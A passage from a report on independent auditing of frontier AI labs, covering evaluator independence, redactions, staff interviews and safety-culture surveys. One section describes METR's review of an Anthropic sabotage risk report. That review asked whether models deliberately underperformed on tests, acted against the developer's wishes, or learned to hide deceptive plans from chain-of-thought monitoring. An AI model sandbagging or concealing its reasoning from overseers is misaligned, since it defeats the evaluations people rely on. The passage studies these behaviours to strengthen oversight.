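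Boeing selected and managed the engineers who approved the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf, although aviation has been held up as an example of independent checking. A licensed AI verifier could become just as dependent on a lab that could choose it and replace it every year. A regulator could prevent this by assigning each lab a licensed verifier for a fixed term.

Payment creates a similar problem. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, as saying the groups need "a viable business model". METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they provide access and free use of their models. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised funding commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. It therefore doesn't need any one lab's goodwill for financial reasons,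 but it does need a lab's goodwill to study that lab's unreleased models. METR has disclosed that the access and free use give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

Accenture, Faculty's parent company, has a more obvious conflict of interest. It works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's products to large companies, so its sales could suffer if Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned this, and Anthropic did not respond to NPR's questions.

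Evaluators and lab employees also know each other. METR works out of a research centre that hosts some lab staff, and has disclosed that some people involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. An evaluator who hopes to work at a lab may avoid offending it. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, said that people with enough expertise will probably have met during their careers. A ban on all such ties would therefore leave very few qualified auditors.

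Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, required disclosure of financial ties, and standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. OpenAI's November protocols include a section on waiting periods.

The labs worry that an evaluator who moves between employers could take secrets to a competitor. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion in October included having lab employees watch evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Having colleagues watch could stop employees from speaking frankly to evaluators. The bar on working at two labs at once would do little harm if the evaluation group had enough staff.

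### Publishing and redacting the findings

In September 2026 Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of the two said Anthropic's position seemed to have changed by October 8.

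Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it has worked with before have control over their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. In OpenAI's summer trial, however, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what the company had redacted.

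| Arrangement | Company's power over publication | What readers learn about redactions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | No approval of the report, but each company could keep its own private information out | METR noted a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Hugging Face inquiry at OpenAI | OpenAI could redact private information | The evaluators said whether redactions affected their conclusions |
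| Three-week trial at OpenAI | OpenAI got a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact | The evaluators could not independently disclose redactions |
| METR at Anthropic | No veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices, but a right to redact narrow categories | METR can publicly object without revealing the content |

The lab and the evaluator still have to agree on what counts as a legitimate secret. Anthropic does this by setting in advance the categories of information it can redact. A contract could also require the evaluator to publish the number of redactions, the category of each, and whether any changes a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the board, and in some cases a regulator, should get the full text.

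Evaluators who can read the passages withheld from a public report can at least judge whether they matter. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it had access to five passages withheld from the public, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). For its review of an earlier Anthropic report, it also interviewed key employees (METR, 2025). In both reviews, METR tried to indicate which of its conclusions rested on private evidence, so that readers would know where they had to take METR's word.

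The METR (2026) review of the February report appeared on May 8, when the company may already have been using stronger models that METR had not assessed. OpenAI wants a delay so that it can fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is reasonable for a security hole, provided the contract sets a final date and lets the evaluator check the repair.

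A company can also influence a report without using formal power. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR wrote that it contested redactions to its Frontier Risk Report only when it had a fairly strong reason. It also left out some unflattering claims that it judged neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. In the Hugging Face inquiry, METR and Redwood changed the report's emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. They said that the risk of deterring labs from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had affected their judgment.

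METR replies that it stands by its conclusions and that it had more editorial independence on the Frontier Risk Report than under earlier arrangements, some of which required a company's approval. METR also deserves credit for disclosing the pressure, which readers would not otherwise have known about. Readers can allow for it by giving little weight to a friendly tone and more to any specific criticism that remains in the final text.

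### If the company withdraws

The four companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report could leave without any public notice until they approved the use of their private information. Readers therefore can't tell from the published list whether a fifth company took part and left. If three of the ten companies in such an exercise had serious problems and left silently, the report would describe seven sound companies, and readers wouldn't know about the other three.

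METR let companies withdraw without a public announcement, partly to maintain good relations, and some might not have joined a first trial otherwise. For a regular audit, the evaluator should publish the list of participants before work begins and announce any withdrawal, with its date. The contract could also keep access open for 90 days after either side gives notice, so that a company can't end the work as soon as it hears about a bad result.

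When financial auditors can't get the evidence they need, they qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, with a fair process for settling disputes. An auditor could apply the same rule to individual requests. If the invented company won't show the approval record for one release, the auditor should report that release as unapproved and include the company's explanation.

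### Whether six people can cover a large lab

When Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." In comments collected by Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argued that the six will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Both men work for companies that sell security services.

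Krell is right about the volume of transcripts. Anthropic's systems flag roughly 100,000 each week. If all six evaluators spent a 40-hour week reading them, at five minutes each, they would get through 2,880, or about 3%. They could have AI agents do more of the reading, as the team in the Hugging Face inquiry did, but that team warned that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers.

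An auditor can discover a common failure without reading everything. If staff break a rule in 1% of cases, a random sample of 300 cases has about a 95% chance of including at least one breach, and six people could check that many in a week. If the breach happens once in 10,000 cases, the chance falls to about 3%. A team of six can therefore find out whether Anthropic routinely follows its rules, as long as they draw the sample themselves from a complete list. They are much less likely to discover a single hidden project, and would probably need an employee to tell them about it.

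### What laws and the White House accord require

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump has called it "morally binding". The one-page text does not specify how the reviews should work, so a company could probably satisfy it with a four-day test by an evaluator of its choice. OpenAI has already cited its November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord.

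NPR reported that month that no law required outside evaluation, and that the European Union's AI Act only recommends it for large developers. Illinois's SB 315 will change this in the United States by requiring annual audits starting in 2028. Those audits could still be little more than AAL-1 if the lab picks the auditor and limits the records the auditor can see. The federal bill that Anthropic drafted would stop states from requiring independent evaluation, so Congress could override the Illinois rule before the first audit.

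Two California bills take other approaches. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would make AI auditors enrol with the state before they carry out audits that state law requires, and would let people report auditors for misconduct. SB 813, in its early 2025 form, would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers, who would then have a defence against some lawsuits over harm. That protection would encourage labs to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. Neither bill, in those versions, would order a lab to have an audit. Legislators often rewrite such bills, so the latest texts may differ.

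Until 2028, evaluators in the United States mostly have to bargain with AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms to them". A group that refuses a five-day test on its own may lose the work to a competitor, but the groups could do better by refusing together. More than 200 researchers, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter setting minimum conditions, such as independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The letter will have more effect if evaluation groups turn down contracts that don't meet its conditions.

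## Interviewing staff and testing what they say

Access to a company's records doesn't help with events that nobody recorded. At the invented company, the files may show that testers finished on March 3 and that customers got the model on March 10. Suppose an engineer strengthened the model on March 6, and an evaluator objected only in conversation. To hear about it, the auditor has to interview one of the few people who know, and that person has to be willing to talk.

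### The chance of hearing about a breach

Suppose 200 people worked on the model, 10 of them know about the breach, and the auditor interviews 15 of the 200 at random. The chance of missing all ten is 185/200 × 184/199 × … × 176/191, or about 45%, so the auditor has about a 55% chance of meeting at least one. But people who know about a breach may not mention it. If each of the ten has a 30% chance of mentioning it when interviewed, the auditor's chance of hearing about it drops to about 20%.

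| How the auditor chooses (invented cases) | Interviews | Chance that someone who knows would speak | Chance of hearing about the breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random from all 200 | 15 | 30% | 20% |
| At random from all 200 | 30 | 30% | 37% |
| At random from all 200 | 15 | 80% | 47% |
| From the team of 20 that includes all ten | 5 | 30% | 56% |
| From the team of 20 that includes all ten | 15 | 30% | 93% |

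Interviewers learn more from five interviews in the right team than from 30 spread across the company. They can also learn more by making people freer to speak than by doubling the number of interviews.

The calculation assumes that each person decides independently whether to talk, but colleagues probably react to the same events, such as OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. If fear keeps all ten silent 70% of the time, the auditor's chance can't rise above 30%, even if the auditor meets them all. If the company picks the 15 interviewees, it can reduce the chance to zero.

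### Choosing the witnesses

The auditor doesn't know in advance which team has the information, but can narrow the search by listing everyone whose work the commitment affects.

| Witness | What this person may have seen | Record to compare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluator | Tests the team dropped, or results that changed between drafts | Test logs and earlier drafts of the system card |
| Post-training engineer | Changes to the model after the tests | Version history |
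| Infrastructure engineer | Test runs that lost their chips to another team | Records of which jobs ran, and when |
| Launch manager | Requests for more time, and who refused them | Tickets and calendars |
| Safeguards engineer on call | Filters that someone switched off, or alerts that nobody answered | Alert logs |
| Recent leaver | Objections that a manager overruled | The leaver's old tickets, and notes from the exit interview |

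Auditors may overlook infrastructure engineers, who are useful to interview because they have little stake in whether a model passes its tests and the company is less likely to have prepared them. These engineers can also explain how to read the computing records, which an outsider would otherwise have to take on trust.

People who have recently left the company no longer depend on a manager's goodwill, although some still own shares in it and may worry about them. What former staff know goes out of date quickly, so the auditor should focus on those who left within the past year. The company should confirm in writing that its confidentiality agreements do not stop them from talking to the auditor.

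The auditor should choose interviewees from a complete staff list that includes contractors. Most should come from the teams involved, with a few picked at random from elsewhere. The company may have a good reason to withdraw a name, such as parental leave, but the auditor should choose the replacement and state the number of substitutions in the audit report.

### Keeping interviews private

If a manager or company lawyer sits in on an interview, the company knows who told the auditor what. US nuclear regulations let government inspectors consult privately with workers at a plant. Auditors of AI companies have no such right and must negotiate for private interviews. On October 14, 2026, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, publish assessments promptly and be open about limits on access, according to Reuters.

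Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Anthropic has encouraged staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague, except for a few restricted categories. Clubic reports that model architecture is one of these categories, but that Anthropic generally tries to share even this information after an internal review if the stakes justify it.

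This instruction should help honest employees by telling them in advance what they can discuss. An engineer who tells METR about a skipped test can point to the instruction if a manager later complains. But encouragement to talk is weaker than a promise not to punish people for what they say. California's SB 53 does not protect disclosures to outside evaluators, so the audit contract should include that promise, and interviewees should get a copy beforehand.

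The contract also limits what the auditor can promise. Reuters saw one contract that barred an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent. An employee might reasonably assume that anything they tell an evaluator could reach the public, so the auditor should explain any such restriction before the interview begins.

METR's evaluators at Anthropic use company hardware, so a cautious employee might assume the company could read messages sent to them. An auditor can offer to meet in person, away from the office, and keep interview notes on a machine the company doesn't control.

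### What to ask

"Does the company take testing seriously?" is a poor question, because almost everyone will say yes, and many will mean it. Questions about particular events are harder to answer with an opinion:

- When did your team last skip or shorten a test, and who decided?
- Which release did the company last delay for safety reasons, and for how long?
- When did someone last overrule an objection, and what happened to the person who made it?
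- Which parts of this did you see yourself?
- Where could an outsider find a record of it?
- Who else knows about it?

The question about records gives the auditor something to verify, and the one about other people often leads to witnesses the auditor would not have picked from a staff list. Someone who answers "never" to the first question may work on an unusually disciplined team, or may have stopped noticing shortcuts. The auditor can follow up by asking how the team managed its most rushed launch.

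The auditor should ask executives and the people who ran the tests the same questions before showing either group any documents. If the executives recall three releases that the company delayed for safety and the evaluators recall none, the auditor can check the records for those three dates.

### Checking the answers

Suppose an evaluator at the invented company says that her team ran every required test on the version customers received. The auditor can compare cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a model's weights that change if anyone alters the weights. If the hash in the test log differs from the hash of the released model, the team tested a different version. Computing records show whether the tests could have run in full. If the full set needs 2,000 chip-hours and the records show 300, the team ran about 15% of it, unless someone found a method that needs less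 computing. The ticketing system may also show that someone marked a test "won't do" two nights before the launch.

The auditor should export these records directly instead of asking the company for a selection. An incomplete set can look complete, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found. Records also contain errors. For example, a busy engineer may close 30 tickets at once without doing the work. If a witness's answer conflicts with a record, the auditor should ask the witness about it before deciding which is wrong.

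Sometimes an outsider can't check an answer directly. In its review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk, METR asked how the company had calculated the increase in effective compute between two models. Anthropic explained its methods, but METR could not directly verify the estimates. In such cases, an auditor should describe the figure as the company's own estimate.

### How METR has used assurances and interviews

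METR introduced an "assurance checklist" for its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. The checklist sets out assumptions that the evaluation depends on, and the company has to state whether each one is true. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results and monitoring were not misleading.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a fuller version of the process. The sabotage report argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against Anthropic's wishes. METR asked the company to confirm assumptions such as these, with a short explanation of each answer:

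- nobody had trained the model in a way meant to quietly reduce a dangerous capability
- nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on tests, and the company had run monitoring that should have caught it
- training had not directly penalised the model for revealing plans to deceive in its chain of thought
- METR had access to the model that was good enough to bring out its best performance

METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the company's answers, presumably so that they could object to anything they knew was wrong. It then asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, to check for misrepresentations. These requests conflict, because employees who have read the answers are no longer independent witnesses. An auditor can avoid the problem by holding the interviews before circulating the answers.

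Anthropic posted an open call on Slack for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and METR could contact them and other employees privately to arrange one-to-one interviews. By the time it published the review, METR had interviewed only one person, who did not substantially contradict the company. This is very weak reassurance, because if one in ten suitable employees had known that an answer was wrong, a single interview would have had a 90% chance of missing it. Volunteers may also be unusually loyal or unhappy.

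A written follow-up was more useful than the interview. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model penalized for revealing bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down but still have them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. It revised parts of its report and later published information about the problem in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

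The wrong answer apparently came from miscommunication inside Anthropic rather than an intent to mislead METR. A formal assurance is only as reliable as the inquiry behind it, so an auditor should ask who supplied each answer and what that person checked. METR's published guidance on assessing developers now includes the question of whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment.

After the correction, METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. But the review process improved the report. An earlier draft of METR's review raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version raised 9 and 3, some of them new.

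METR could not publish Anthropic's answers, so outsiders can't compare them with what they learn later. The checklist also focused on the model. An auditor checking whether a company keeps its commitments could ask for different assurances, for example that no team skipped a required test and that everyone with stop authority saw the results before release.

METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy related to sabotage. That answer covers only reports that reached the company, so an auditor should also ask staff the same question.

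Companies also rely on what their staff tell them. By February 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of the company's autonomy tests. METR found that Anthropic therefore based its conclusion about the model's ability to automate research mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. Experienced researchers may well judge this ability better than a test the model can already pass. But if one researcher in ten disagreed with the company's conclusion, a random group of 16 would include no dissenter about 19% of the time. An auditor should find out how Anthropic picked the 16 and whether their managers could see their answers.

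### Safety-culture surveys

Interviews can reach only a small part of a large workforce. Nuclear power companies also use surveys to measure "safety culture", a term that became common after international experts used it to analyze the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Workers rate how much they agree with statements about their workplace, for example that managers put safety ahead of production. US inspectors also ask plant workers whether they would hesitate to raise a safety concern, and whether they know of anyone who suffered for doing so.

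There is modest evidence that survey scores predict incidents. A 2014 study by Stephanie Morrow and two colleagues compared survey answers from almost 3,000 workers with the safety performance of nearly every US nuclear site. Sites with better scores tended to perform better at the time, but the link with later performance was less certain. A 2010 review of studies across many industries, led by the psychologist Jeremy Beus, found that past injuries predicted an organisation's scores better than the scores predicted later injuries. A poor score may therefore partly reflect an accident that everybody already knows about. In the same review, the best predictor of injuries was whether workers thought management was committed to safety.

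A good overall result can also hide a serious warning. In March 2010, reviewers surveyed the crew of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig and judged the rig relatively strong in many core aspects of safety management. But 46% of those surveyed felt that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The rig exploded the next month, killing 11 people. Boeing's 2016 survey about pressure on its engineers also contained a warning, two years before the first 737 MAX crash. An auditor should therefore read the answers to individual questions instead of relying on the average.

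Company-wide averages hide problems in small teams. If 90% of a company's 2,000 technical staff say they can raise concerns, and the share in one 20-person launch team then falls from 90% to 40%, the overall score drops by only half a percentage point.

Aviation has methods that rely less on people's opinions. Some airlines put trained observers in the cockpit during ordinary flights to record errors, and promise not to punish the crew. An auditor could watch a lab's release meeting, although the participants would probably be more careful than usual. Since 1976, NASA has also collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others on behalf of the US aviation regulator. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and the regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own accidental violations.

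AI companies could adopt much of this fairly easily. An outside body could run the same survey at every lab each year, keep respondents' names to itself, and compare managers' answers with those of their staff. The expert panel that reviewed Boeing in 2024 made this comparison and found a disconnect between senior management and other employees over safety culture. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as safety culture, plus extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents.

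The scores would be much harder to interpret than they are in nuclear power, where researchers can compare dozens of similar plants with long incident records. Only a handful of frontier developers exist, and they define and disclose incidents differently. At a company that more than doubles in a year, most of the people who answer the second survey weren't there for the first, so a better score may only mean that new employees are still enthusiastic. Nuclear workers know fairly well what a dangerous failure looks like, but AI researchers disagree about this, so a team could sincerely give itself high marks while running a test that can't detect the danger.

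Anonymity is also harder to protect. Thousands of pilots could have written a report about a confusing runway sign, but perhaps only four people could have described a particular fault in a bioweapon filter, so removing the name from that report would do little to hide who wrote it.

### Witnesses who mislead, and witnesses at risk

Some staff will have been coached. Preparation alone is no sign of deceit, because a lawyer can properly explain to staff which subjects are confidential. It is more suspicious if five engineers describe a launch in the same unusual phrase, or if they remember the official reason for a decision but nothing about the meeting where it was made. The auditor can ask each of them who prepared them for the interview, then ask about an event the company did not expect to come up.

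A witness with a grievance may still be telling the truth. An evaluator who missed a promotion has a reason to exaggerate, but she may have missed it because she held up a launch. The auditor should separate what she saw from her theory about why it happened, and look for a record or a second witness to support her account of what she saw. The auditor should also give the company a chance to correct errors before publication, but has to word the allegation so that it doesn't reveal its source.

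Honest employees with no grievance can mislead an auditor too, because each sees only part of the work. At the invented company, the evaluator who says her team tested the model and the post-training engineer who says he made a routine improvement could both be telling the truth. Neither would know that customers got an untested version until somebody compared their dates. The auditor can guard against this by building one timeline from all the interviews and marking whether the interviewee saw, heard about or assumed each event.

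The interviewer's background can also affect what staff say and how much of it the interviewer believes. Clubic reports that critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubt that METR is independent of Anthropic, because METR emerged from the AI safety movement and Anthropic has ties to it. Staff may speak more freely to interviewers who share their concerns, but those interviewers may believe them too readily. Adding someone from financial auditing or aviation to the interview team would help.

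Sources are hardest to protect in small teams. If three people knew about a skipped test and the auditor interviewed only one of them, the company can work out who disclosed it. To prevent this, the auditor can interview the whole team, including people who probably know nothing, and give everyone the same amount of time. Interviewing everyone also greatly improves the chance of hearing about a breach.

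The auditor can use an interview to find a document and then cite the document in the report. After the employee mentions the March 6 change, the auditor can request the version history for every release that year and find the change there. If no record exists and only one person could have known, the auditor should ask that person's permission before publishing anything and accept a refusal. The auditor can still recommend in the report that the company record every change made after testing.

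Interviewed staff should still be protected after the auditor leaves. A year later, the auditor could check whether they were dismissed, given pay rises or promoted at the same rates as similar colleagues. This is another reason to interview many people, because a comparison based on only two or three would mean very little and could expose them.
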